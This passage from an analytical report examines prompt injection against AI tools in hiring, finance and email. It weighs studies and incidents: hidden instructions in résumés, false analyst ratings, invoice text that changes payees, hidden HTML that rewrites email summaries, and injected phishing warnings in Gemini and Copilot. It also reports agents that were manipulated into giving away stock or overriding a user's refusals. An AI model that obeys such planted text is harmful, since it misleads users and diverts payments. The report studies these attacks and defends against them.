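| GPT-4o-mini | One of ten equals | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Stronger candidate | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Weaker candidate | 0.0 | 2.6 | 7 |

Seen this way, DeepSeek-V3.2 was close to obeying every time it received an order. Among equals, bare praise worked just as well, presumably because the model had nothing else to separate the candidates. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often gave in to orders. (Its 0.6 for praise among equals is suspect. The paper reports that the résumé rose in only 7.4% of rounds, so nearly every rise would have to be from last place to first.)

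When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked résumés containing injected orders, a weaker candidate beat at least one candidate with twice the experience in about nine tenths of trials or more, and usually beat most of them. This follows from the average gain of 6.5 places. The five weaker candidates' average starting place among the ten can't have been worse than 8, so their average finish was about 1.5 or better. With an average that close to first place, a weaker candidate can have finished sixth or lower, behind all five stronger ones, in at most about a tenth of trials. Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection can "occasionally" lift a weaker candidate above a stronger one, which is much too mild for this result. "Occasionally" better describes GPT-4o-mini, whose weaker candidates rose in 46% of trials with injected orders and 7% with injected praise.

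The benefit collapsed when many candidates used the same trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, hardly any résumé gained once about 80% of the pool had the sentence. Part of this decline is arithmetic and would occur even if the model always obeyed the injection. If k of the ten candidates inject and the model ranks all of them on top, they gain an average of (10 − k) / 2 places, which is 4.5 when one candidate injects, 1 when eight do and 0 when all ten do. The honest minority would still be at the bottom of the ranking.

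But arithmetic explains only part of the collapse. If eight résumés contained the injection and the model followed it but otherwise kept its original order, about two thirds of the eight would still move up at least one place. The model seems to give less weight to a sentence that appears in nearly every résumé.

In practice, the case where several résumés in a pool contain instructions hardly matters yet. At the hireEZ rate, fewer than one in a hundred pools of ten résumés would contain even one with an instruction, so a real applicant who tries this will nearly always be the only one in the pool, which is when the trick worked best.

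It is unclear how far these numbers carry over to real hiring. The synthetic résumés shared one template, and years of experience were the main sign of quality. Real applicants differ in dozens of ways, which gives a model more to weigh against one sentence of praise. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, is long outdated. The experiment also put the raw text of all ten résumés into a single context, whereas many commercial systems first sort each résumé into fields.

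### A wider test, and the price of its defences

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used more realistic material in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. They paired 1,000 LinkedIn profiles with jobs each owner might plausibly apply for, drawn from 1,000 advertisements, and tested a random sample of 150 pairs. The model rated each candidate as a strong match, a potential match or no match. An attack succeeded if it raised the rating by at least one level.

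The researchers planted four kinds of text: an instruction, a hidden list of keywords from the job advertisement, an invented job history, and a claim that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. They placed each kind in four positions.

| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented experience | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
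| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |

The false requirements worked best on most models. However, that text was also long and repetitive and included instructions on what verdict to give, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false requirements. Some of the lower figures may be partly due to chance, since verdicts on borderline candidates vary between runs.

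Hidden keywords, which real applicants favour, were the least effective method on nearly every model. They may still be a sensible choice, because a keyword list can work on an older search filter as well as on a language model, and applicants don't know which one an employer uses.

The last two rows show the same model with different amounts of reasoning before it answers, and it does much better when it reasons for longer. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's approach to safety training made the GPT-5 family vulnerable, but this would not explain the difference between the two settings. An employer with thousands of applications has a strong incentive to pick the fast, cheap setting with less reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

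Three annotators with hiring experience judged 61 pairs to check whether the attacks promoted clearly unsuitable people. They barely agreed with each other, but all three rejected 19 of the pairs. The models accepted 5.3% of these without an attack and 42.2% with one.

Mu and colleagues also tried two defences. The first was a line in the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The second was extra training, on general text, to notice instructions that don't belong. They then measured how the defences affected applicants who had planted nothing.

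| Defence | Average fall in attack success | Clean applications accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 46.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 10.1 points | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 15.4 points | 35.9% |
| Both | 26.3 points | 26.8% |

The paper reports that using both defenses raises the false rejection rate by 19.4 percentage points. This means the model rejects about 42% of the honest applicants it would have accepted without them.

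At realistic rates of cheating, these defences would do much more harm than good. If the benchmark's averages applied to 1,000 applicants, ten of whom had hidden something in their résumés, both defences together would stop two or three successful manipulations and reject about 190 honest people. A "false rejection" here means that the model changed its own earlier verdict, and some of those verdicts were surely debatable, given how little the human annotators agreed. Even so, an employer that wants to add a warning to its screening prompt should first test it on résumés with no hidden content.

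When two models in the benchmark screened the same 463 applications with no attack present, one accepted 80% and the other 20%. The employer's choice of model can therefore affect an applicant's outcome more than anything hidden in the file.

### What applicants and recruiters report

The most striking success story in The Star is that of a recent psychology graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé. She then added hidden prompts written by ChatGPT, sent about 30 more applications, and got six interviews and eventually a job. Luck alone would rarely produce such a jump, but the second batch went to different employers at a later date, and nobody knows whether any of them screened with a language model. The article also features her because her result was remarkable, and people who tried the same thing and heard nothing are less likely to appear in the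 news.

Other stories have the same weakness. A London consultant received five interview invitations within days of adding a hidden line, and at least one recruiter rejected him after finding it. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* cites a Reddit post by a man who said he got an interview within 24 hours. The blogger asks whether the hidden text was the cause and answers "Who knows."

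An employer could run a simple, fair test of its own screening tool on a few hundred past applications, without affecting any real applicant. It would run the tool on each application with and without a planted sentence and compare the results.

Recruiters' accounts are better evidence that applicants hide text in their applications, and they show what happens to some who get caught. A recruiter at the software company Commercetools finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate each time. A British recruiter who found a hidden line phoned the applicant instead, and they laughed about it. He told a newspaper that some managers admire the initiative and others call it deceit. People Matters, citing a Business Insider report, describes an application for a legal and compliance job at a captioning company that contained about 1,500 hidden characters.

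ManpowerGroup's experience suggests that the reported cases are incomplete. The company found some prompts only after they had got through, and one applicant put more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a portrait photo.

### Complaints, investigations and performance reviews

HR departments also use language models on text written by current employees. Ohio Employer Law Blog describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an employee's complaint contains instructions for the AI to describe the allegations as credible. In the other, a document in an investigation contains instructions to ignore contrary evidence. Neither the blog nor Mintz cites a real workplace case.

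The closest real incident happened in Brazil, where, according to Mintz, two lawyers hid text in a petition telling the court's AI tools not to challenge it. The court found the text and fined them. A workplace investigation is much like a lawsuit in that opposing sides with a lot at stake submit documents, and a busy person may ask for a summary of the file. But in court an opposing lawyer reads every page, while an internal investigator may be the only reader.

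Performance reviews may be easier to manipulate than hiring, though this is an inference from how the two processes work. An employee who writes a self-assessment may have the same assistant as the manager who will summarise it, and can test different wordings beforehand, whereas an applicant can't see the employer's software. The manager may also be comparing a few colleagues with similar records, and a single sentence of praise had a large effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when candidates were equally matched. However, the manager knows the employees, and an employee who gets caught could lose their job.

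None of this requires hidden text. Self-assessments are supposed to contain self-praise, so a sentence calling the year's results outstanding can appear in plain view. Baxi and colleagues' praise sentence added no qualification, and no filter could reasonably remove such a sentence from a document where it belongs.

### Rejecting the wrong person

Some employers reject all applicants whose files contain hidden text. Before adopting that rule, an employer should consider how often it would reject applicants who did nothing wrong.

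In the hireEZ sample, about 110 of the 793 résumés flagged by the rule-based detector were false alarms, or one in 560 of all the résumés it processed. At that rate, a company with 100,000 applications a year would wrongly accuse about 180 people, typically because of a decorative heading or a leftover watermark. Acting only when both detectors agreed would have produced no false alarms in the hand-checked sample and still caught about 71% of the cases that the two detectors found between them.

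Even a correct detection doesn't prove intent. Tianlong Chen, one of the study's authors, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text. An applicant who paid for a résumé service or downloaded a free design may never have seen the words. The hand check can't show whether this happened, because it covered only the text's purpose and not who added it.

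*ResumeShield* treats wrongly flagging a real candidate as a harm in itself. Its scoring keeps several weak signals from adding up to the most serious rating, and it can send a doubtful file to a person. That seems right, and it should take little work. The rule-based detector flagged 1.3% of résumés, and it marks the suspicious passage, so a recruiter could check each one quickly. Recruiters can usually delete the hidden text and assess what remains. If the text looks deliberate and the job calls for particular trust, they can ask the applicant about it, as the British recruiter did.

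### What the law requires of employers

Employment law mostly predates prompt injection, but it still makes employers responsible for how they select people. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids selection methods that disproportionately exclude people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, unless the method is job-related and necessary for the business. This applies both to the screening model and to any rule about hidden text in résumés.

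There is some reason to check whether automatic rejection would affect applicants from some regions more than others. In hireEZ's matching product, the detector flagged 1.29% of résumés from Asia, 1.23% from Europe and 1.01% from North America. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into these differences or using them to judge individuals. The differences could come from applicants' behaviour, but they could also come from templates and conversion software, in which case automatic rejection would penalise people for the tools they used to make their résumés.

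To defend a decision, an employer needs records that show how it was made. US federal rules require most employers to keep application records for at least a year. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep records for four years, including data from the automated system. For a case involving hidden text, the useful records are the original file, the text that the software extracted from it, the score, the flagged passage and the name of the person who decided. The PDF alone may not be enough, because different software can extract different text from the same file.

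An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or discipline in a way that has a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to tell people when they use AI for such decisions. An employer can violate the ban without meaning to discriminate, so the fact that someone manipulated the model is unlikely to be much of an excuse.

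The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor performance. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their output. Employers must assign competent people to oversee them, keep their automatic logs for at least six months, and inform the applicants and workers concerned. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027.

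The General Data Protection Regulation already gives European applicants some protection. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human review. An applicant whom a detector rejects automatically, without a recruiter opening the file, has a strong claim to that review.

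## Invoices, financial reports and payment decisions

A finance department may use AI to give advice or to take action. Advisory tools summarise annual reports, draft credit assessments or compare suppliers, and a person then decides. Agents assign invoices to accounts, change suppliers' bank details or release payments, sometimes with little supervision. An attacker can profit from an advisory tool just by shifting an opinion, but stealing through an agent requires getting a specific wrong payment past checks that accountants set up long before language models existed.

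### Hidden praise in a report on tokenised deposits

In April 2026, Pilsoo Kim, a senior researcher at the Korea Financial Telecommunications & Clearings Institute, pointed out hidden text in a report on tokenised deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens) published by RWA.io, a platform for tokenised assets. Kim, who regularly works with a database of financial research, noticed the planted passages when he converted the PDF to plain text. He alerted Rich Turrin, a newsletter writer who had just covered the report, as Turrin recounts in *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*.

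The hidden text, on the cover and page 9, contained instructions for AI tools that summarised the report. The tools were to portray RWA.io positively, credit the main conclusions to its data and present its platform as the recommended solution. RWA.io's chief executive told Turrin that the company hadn't known about the text, remained accountable for it and was looking for its source. Turrin suspects a hired editor or formatter added it. As with résumé templates, a file's named author may not have written everything in it.

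Planted text has reached published financial research as well as résumés. To test its effect, Turrin uploaded the PDF to four assistants and asked each for the recommended solution or leading source in the field. SuperGrok and ChatGPT named RWA.io, and Gemini named Canton Networks. Claude also named RWA.io, but warned that the file contained hidden instructions to promote the company. Turrin concluded that the injection had worked on two of the four.

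The test can't support that conclusion. Turrin designed the question to match the injected text, and anyone who asks for the leading source in a report published by RWA.io might well get RWA.io as the answer without any hidden text. Claude gave the same answer while openly identifying the injection, which fits this explanation. Turrin also had no clean copy for comparison and reports only one answer from each of the four assistants, so the hidden text could have had a large effect or none. A better test would ask for an ordinary summary of the PDF many times, both with and without the hidden text in the file.

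### Moving a rating without giving an order

Hu and Zhao (2026) did make that kind of comparison for investment ratings in *Fin-Bias*. They collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies from Yahoo Finance. The reports average about 4,000 tokens, and the first sentence of each gives the analyst's rating (bullish, neutral or bearish). They told 19 models to analyse the reports logically and give their own ratings. They used three versions of each report: the original, one without the first sentence, and one with a false rating in that sentence.

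Their "herding score" is the share of reports on which the model's rating m agrees with a given rating a:

H = (1/N) Σ I(mᵢ, aᵢ)

Here N is the number of reports, and I is 1 if the two ratings are the same and 0 if they differ. The rating a is the analyst's real rating in the first two columns below and the false one in the third.

| Model | Real rating removed | Real rating shown | False rating shown | Most it could match the false rating without seeing it |
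|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% | 10.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% | 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the others. The false rating always differed from the analyst's. With no rating in the report, GPT-4 agreed with the analyst 89.5% of the time, so it could have chosen the same rating as the false one in at most 10.5% of reports. When the false rating was added, GPT-4 chose it in 48.8% of reports. One sentence therefore changed GPT-4's rating in at least 38% of reports, although the rest of each report still supported the analyst's rating. The exception is Gemma 7B, on which the false rating had no detectable effect. The paper puts the average for false ratings at about 30%, but its figures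 for the 19 models average 38%.

Giving weight to an expert's rating is reasonable when the rating is real. It's harder to defend here, because the instructions called for an independent rating and the false one contradicted the analysis below it. In practice, the model also can't check whether the analyst wrote the rating.

Two features of the data limit what the study shows about attacks. Analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish, so most of the false ratings were less favourable than the real ones, whereas a company that plants text in its own report wants a more favourable rating. The study also can't show that a swayed model gives worse investment advice. The analysts' ratings matched later stock returns only about 33% of the time, while answering "neutral" for every company would have been right 40% of the time. Hu and Zhao tried deleting every sentence that contained a strongly opinionated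 word, which improved most models' accuracy by a few points but still left all of them below 40%. This filter would not remove a false fact stated in neutral language.

Text unrelated to the company can also change a score. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models extracts from 3,575 US company filings and asked for a neutral score from −1 to +1, plus a separate score suited to the user. Giving the model a role, such as short seller or risk manager, changed the neutral score by 0.20 on average. Part of this change occurred because the search step retrieved different passages for each role, but 69% of the effect remained on average when every role received identical passages. The effect was smaller, but still present, when the model had a neutral role and the prompt described the same outlook as the user's preference.

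An outside attacker can't normally write the role description, so these results show a sensitivity rather than a ready-made attack. But together with *Fin-Bias*, they show that planted text can change a recommendation without containing a command. It would be data injection, for example, if a supplier's offer falsely stated in visible text that an independent reviewer had rated the company the lowest risk in its field.

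### One invoice from inbox to payment run

The software company SAP describes how an agent might handle a supplier's email about a late invoice. The agent reads the email and checks with other agents whether the goods arrived and whether the invoice is eligible for payment or has already been paid. It then proposes actions to a procurement employee, who chooses one. Other companies let agents do more of this without an employee's involvement.

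Suppose a furniture supplier emails an invoice for $18,400 to a customer's shared mailbox. The invoice contains text planted by the supplier or by someone who has broken into its email account. The table follows the invoice through a typical process and marks where the planted text could have an effect. The table is based on how such systems work, not on observed attacks.

| Step | What the agent does | What planted text could change |
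|---|---|---|
| Reading the email | Recognises an invoice and decides how soon to handle it | Urgency, through a claimed late fee or a threat to stop deliveries |
| Extracting the details | Copies the amount, due date and account number into fields | Amount, payee or urgency |
| Finding the supplier | Links the invoice to the supplier's stored record, including its bank account | Payee, if the agent treats a new account number as an update |
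| Coding | Charges the cost to an account and a department | The approver, and so how carefully anyone looks at the amount |
| Matching | Compares the invoice with the order and delivery record, and explains differences | Amount, through an invented reason for a higher price |
| Approval | Summarises the invoice for a manager or approves it | Any of the three, if the summary omits a change |
| Payment run | Adds the invoice to a batch for the bank | Urgency, so that money leaves before anyone checks |

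The supplier's stored record is the most valuable target. A well-run system pays the account in that record, whatever account number is on the invoice, so a false number on an invoice diverts no money until a person or an AI agent copies it into the record. After that, every payment meant for the supplier goes to the false account, including payments for genuine invoices.

Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* gives a hypothetical example in which an agent reads text in an invoice's notes field as an instruction, changes the supplier's bank details and moves the payment forward. Because the agent has permission to do all this, the first warning comes when the real supplier asks for its money. Eftsure sells payment checks, so it benefits if readers take the danger seriously, but the example doesn't depend on an unusual system. The invoice email that Barracuda found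 was also an attempt to change payment details.

Changing the payment amount may not require an instruction either. An agent that fills in payment fields from extracted text could inflate a figure a thousandfold, as happened with Li's budget spreadsheet. A later check against the order would probably catch an error that large, but it might miss an extra few hundred dollars.

### What the payments protocol study tested

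Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets agents buy things on people's behalf. It uses three digitally signed records, called mandates: one states what the user wants, one lists the items in the basket and their prices, and one authorises payment. The user approves each mandate, and the signatures prevent anyone from altering it afterwards. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested whether planted text could influence what goes into the mandates before they are signed.

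The researchers built a shopping system of four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and always asked it for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. They ran each condition ten times with made-up data. With clean product descriptions, no irrelevant product came first. When a merchant's description included an instruction to rank its product first, that product came first in all ten runs. In six of those runs, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted, such as a particular brand. In the other four, the product fitted the request well enough that it is harder to blame the injection for the ranking.

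The researchers also tested direct prompt injection, in which a dishonest user typed requests for other customers' stored details. The system exposed another customer's data in two of ten runs and made partial attempts to get it in three more.

Ten runs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. An attack that works 74% of the time would succeed in all ten runs in about one of every twenty ten-run tests, and two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. But the difference between zero and ten successes in the ranking test is far too large to be due to chance.

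This test measured ranking, and the protocol still requires the user to approve the basket, so a buyer who reads it can refuse the wrong shoes. In *Poisoned Mandates*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera claim a much more serious failure. They planted text in one product description and ran it through AP2's reference implementation. They report that the agent overrode a user who had refused seven times, passed eight points that should have required human input, and produced validly signed payments that the user never approved. The abstract gives no success rate, and a reference implementation is example code for developers, not a live payment service. If the result holds up, companies should not let an agent run the approval step for its own transactions.

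The closest parallel to the ranking attack in purchasing is supplier selection, which happens before accounts payable pays the supplier. SAP expects agents to scan suppliers for the cheapest one, and such an agent would read descriptions written by sellers, as the shoe-buying agent did. An earlier simulation supports the comparison. Microsoft and Arizona State University tested hundreds of agents in an artificial marketplace and found them easy to manipulate, according to the OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025).

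An invoice is different because the company has usually already decided what to buy, from whom and at what price, so it can check the invoice against an order. Neither AP2 study tested invoices, bank-detail changes or a company's approval rules, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how often an invoice attack would work. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, cautions that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks rather than under real operating conditions.

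A signature can show that nobody changed a payment after approval, but not that the agent prepared the right payment. A finance manager who approves a batch of 300 payments from an agent's one-page summary can't confirm that from the summary either.

### The $5 million purchase-order story

In one story about AI agents, an attacker supposedly spent three weeks sending a manufacturer's procurement agent helpful-sounding clarifications of the company's purchasing rules, until the agent stopped referring orders below $500,000 to a person. Ten fake orders followed, with a claimed total of $5 million.

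The story traces back to Stellar Cyber's *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026*, a security vendor's article that gives no company name or source. The story's figures are inconsistent, because ten orders that are each under $500,000 must total less than $5 million. The article's dates are also unreliable. On 1 September 2026, it cited research from November and December 2026. It also places a $25 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup in September 2026, which Eftsure correctly dates to early 2024.

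No company statement, court filing, news report or other first-hand account has surfaced, so the story is unverified and unsuitable to cite as an incident. The same is true of another case in the article, in which an unnamed manufacturer loses $3.2 million through a compromised agent that checks suppliers. Even if true, the $5 million story describes purchase orders, not payments. To collect the money, the attacker would still have needed invoices and, in most companies, a record that the goods had arrived.

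As of October 2026, there is no publicly confirmed loss from text planted in an invoice or another financial document. WitnessAI's *agentic ai security incidents* (2026) covers seven incidents of espionage, data theft, destruction and liability to customers, but has no category for diverted payments, although WitnessAI is a vendor with good reason to include such a case. Princeton University's AI blog describes experiments in which researchers manipulated agents that can send cryptocurrency, but these were demonstrations rather than thefts.

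Agents have lost small amounts of real money to people who manipulated them in conversation instead of planting text in a file. In Anthropic's Project Vend, an experiment in which AI agents ran vending machines in offices and newsrooms, customers talked the agents into giving away stock. The losses came to more than $1,000, according to the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025).

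The absence of confirmed losses is only moderately reassuring, because a company that pays the wrong account may classify the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, particularly if it hasn't kept the text its agent read. Another, simpler explanation is that criminals still do well by deceiving people. Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign of over a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executives of target companies and asked their accounts payable staff for nearly $50,000. The sender apparently used AI to write the emails but aimed them at human readers.

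### Which accounting controls help

Companies already have controls against false invoices and dishonest employees, and three of them apply directly to planted text. Three-way matching compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. Separation of duties assigns ordering, confirming delivery and paying to different people. Confirming a change to a supplier's bank details means contacting the supplier through contact information the company had before the request.

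| What the planted text achieves | Three-way matching | Separation of duties | Confirming bank changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real supplier's bank account changes | Misses it | Catches it only if the second person checks the request | Catches it |
| An invoice amount rises | Catches it above the permitted difference | Catches it if the approver sees the order | Misses it |
| The agent pays for something nobody ordered | Catches it | Usually catches it | Misses it |
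| The agent alters the order to fit the invoice | Can miss it | Catches it if the agent has no power to alter orders | Misses it |
| A correct payment leaves early | Misses it | May catch it | Misses it |
| A worse supplier gets the recommendation | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Matching works well against changed amounts because the order and the delivery record come from inside the company. Planted text in the $18,400 invoice can't change what the warehouse counted. But many companies let small differences through to avoid too many queries. If the limit is 2%, a supplier could add up to $368 to this invoice without a query.

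Matching invoices to purchase orders fails as a check if an agent can edit the order. The US Defense Department's Inspector General gives auditors a fraud scenario in which a contractor's staff keep modifying a purchase order so that a subcontractor's invoices will go through, and the chief financial officer approves the practice. The auditors question $70 million in costs, less the $50,000 of the original purchase. An agent assigned to resolve mismatches might also modify the order if planted text gives it a plausible reason.

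Matching also doesn't verify the bank account. Security Magazine describes an unnamed company that was one click away from sending $1.2 million to criminals. The criminals had broken into the email account of the supplier's chief executive, found a genuine invoice and requested a change of bank details. The goods, price and supplier were real, so the invoice could have passed any match. An email asking the supplier for confirmation might have gone to the criminals.

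Separation of duties limits the power that one person or agent holds over a transaction. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Arreola* (2008), a buyer at Los Alamos National Laboratory could make purchases of up to $100,000 without a supervisor's approval and remained responsible for each order until it closed. An agent that reads invoices, edits supplier records and releases payments has even more power than she did, and it regularly reads text written by outsiders.

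Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily restore the separation of duties. The same planted text can sway every agent that reads the invoice. Agents that read only each other's output may trust it too much, as those in Chang and colleagues' email experiment seem to have done with a malicious script. A person or a fixed rule that uses the company's own records is a more independent check, though people can still conspire. Art of Procurement's *A Procurement Crime at Intel* describes an alleged scheme in which an Intel Israel employee and a supplier stole about $842,000.

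Confirming bank changes with the supplier protects against the most direct theft, but only if people do it. In a Baltimore case that didn't involve an AI agent, a fraudster submitted a forged supplier contact form and false bank details. Three city employees approved the account changes, but none of them called the supplier to confirm. The city sent $1.5 million to the wrong account, and more than $800,000 of it was not recovered, according to TechNadu's *Fabricated Entry, Real Payout*.

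*Defending Against Supply Chain Cyber Fraud*, in Supply & Demand Chain Executive, reports a survey in which 69% of companies verified changes to bank details by callback or email, and 31% used automated tools to validate the account. The 69% figure includes both callbacks, which are a strong check, and email, which is a weak one because it fails whenever the attacker controls the supplier's mailbox.

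It is also risky for employees to ask an AI assistant for the supplier's phone number. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents*, the security company Forcepoint found that a document can plant a fake vendor or support contact in an agent's memory, and that the agent may present it as fact months later. The number should therefore come from the signed contract or a supplier record that the agent can't edit. Eftsure similarly recommends keeping checks on payee, amount and timing outside the agent. New suppliers are harder to check this way, because a fraudster who registers a false company also supplies its phone number.

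None of the three controls protects the assistant's advice from manipulation. If hidden text in an offer makes an overpriced supplier look like the best choice, the company will place a genuine order, receive the goods and pay the correct account, so every record will match. Someone can catch the manipulation only before the company places the order, by comparing the assistant's summary with the suppliers' offers.

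## Email summaries and automated mail handling

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, whereas suppliers usually send offers to companies that asked for them. If an assistant reads the mailbox, a stranger's words enter its context. Gmail's mobile app shows summaries without any action by the user, according to TechSpot.

As with office files, the person and the model may read different versions of an email. An email consists of headers, plain text and HTML (the formatting language of web pages), and the user doesn't see all of it, according to IEEE Spectrum. A summariser that takes the raw message also receives any words that the formatting hides.

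### One invoice email, summarised twenty times

In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, in which its researcher Ben Gibney compared a clean email with an altered one. He used a test mailbox with made-up data and a small Outlook add-in. The add-in passed each message to a program that joined the headers and body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model's only instructions from the developer were that it was an email summariser and should summarise the email.

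Both emails were about the same invoice and looked almost identical in Outlook. The recipient of the altered one saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009, including 472 hidden ones. The hidden text contained a claim that the visible message was an outdated draft, a different amount and date, and an instruction not to mention the draft or the notice. Gibney decided what would count as success before running each email ten times.

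| Detail in the summary | Clean email | Altered email |
|---|---|---|
| False amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date, 3 September 2026 at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Real deadline, 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Name of a person in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. No summary combined details from the two versions, so a reader would have seen no contradiction. The only trace in the email was extra blank space above the sign-off, which Gibney notes a sender could easily remove.

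The clean runs show that the model could summarise this invoice correctly. Because the criteria were set in advance, Gibney could not search the summaries afterwards for a difference to count. The test therefore shows that hidden text can completely replace the key facts in an unprotected system's summary without any warning to the reader.

Gibney's test doesn't show how often such attacks work. He set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of words, to zero, so the ten runs were close to repeats of a single calculation. Ten successes are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with another email, wording or model. Gibney expects other models to behave similarly in the same setup, but he tested only this one.

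The altered email also combined hidden false facts with an instruction to use them. A third email with the same hidden facts but no instruction would have tested whether the instruction was necessary. A fourth, with all the text visible, would have tested whether hiding it affected the model's output.

Gibney describes this as the most vulnerable way to build a summariser. He deliberately left out every recommended protection, and his employer sells products that look for such attacks. Because he tested an unprotected summariser in an isolated laboratory, his measurements can't prove that the attack works reliably in production conditions, although he later told the security company ReversingLabs that they do. The result is most relevant to companies that have written their own summariser with a short script and prompt.

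Ordinary payment controls would probably stop a bill for five times the agreed amount. The false date may be harder to catch, since matching the invoice to an order wouldn't necessarily reveal it. Anyone who thought the deadline was 3 September would miss the real one by 13 days.

### False warnings in Gemini and Copilot

Commercial products have protections that Gibney's summariser lacked, but researchers have put false text into these products' summaries too. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), published on 10 July, describes a flaw in Google's Gemini for Workspace that a researcher had reported to 0DIN, the Mozilla Foundation's bug bounty programme for AI. The researcher hid text in an email and made it look like an administrator's instruction. When the recipient clicked to summarise the email, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave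 a phone number to call.

Many mail scanners inspect links and attachments, but the email needed neither. Figueroa rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk but each victim would still have to act on the warning. A journalist who repeated the test got links to active phishing sites into the summary, according to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*. This independently confirms the result, although neither account gives the number of attempts.

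Google responded that it continually updates its collection of malicious prompts, trains its models to resist them and removes suspicious links from summaries, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Removing links could stop the journalist's version of the attack, but not the original, which used a phone number. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* reported that Google also said nobody had yet used the trick in a real attack.

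According to Google's current help page, Gemini may now warn the user about a malicious email, leave the malicious part out of its answer or decline to answer. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Adam Gavish (2026) wrote in April that prompt injection isn't a problem engineers can solve and then move on from. Neither page gives a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the attack has become.

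Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, describes tests of three ways to get an email summary: the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane in Outlook, and Copilot in Teams. A blunt instruction in a short email failed because Copilot detected it and refused to write a summary.

Longer emails that read like ordinary business messages produced less consistent results. The Summarize button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the injected text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused to follow it, but complied in some mail programs. Copilot in Teams was the most compliant and added the attacker's text below a normal summary. Permiso points out that users think of all three as the same Copilot and will favour whichever one gives them an answer.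 Users who get a refusal in Outlook may therefore turn to Teams.

The injected text could be a security alert about an unfamiliar sign-in, with a link for the user to "verify" their identity. In another Permiso test, Copilot looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put some of their content into the attacker's link, so clicking it could send that content to the attacker. Permiso published no success rates for these tests. EchoLeak, a Copilot vulnerability from 2025, also used an email to access company data.

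Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft finished distributing a fix on 11 March. In the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none".

The record lists the flaw as information disclosure, and Permiso reports that Microsoft traced part of the cause to how some mail programs displayed content and handled links. It is therefore unclear whether the fix also prevents false sentences that contain no link and leak no information. Microsoft's general policy is to treat an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, so it has less reason to fix such cases.

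### Why people may believe the assistant's panel

Andi Ahmeti, who found the Copilot flaw for Permiso, thought the most interesting result was how much more convincing the attacker's text looked in the assistant's panel. He says in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) that people have spent years learning to distrust suspicious emails but don't apply that distrust to AI summaries.

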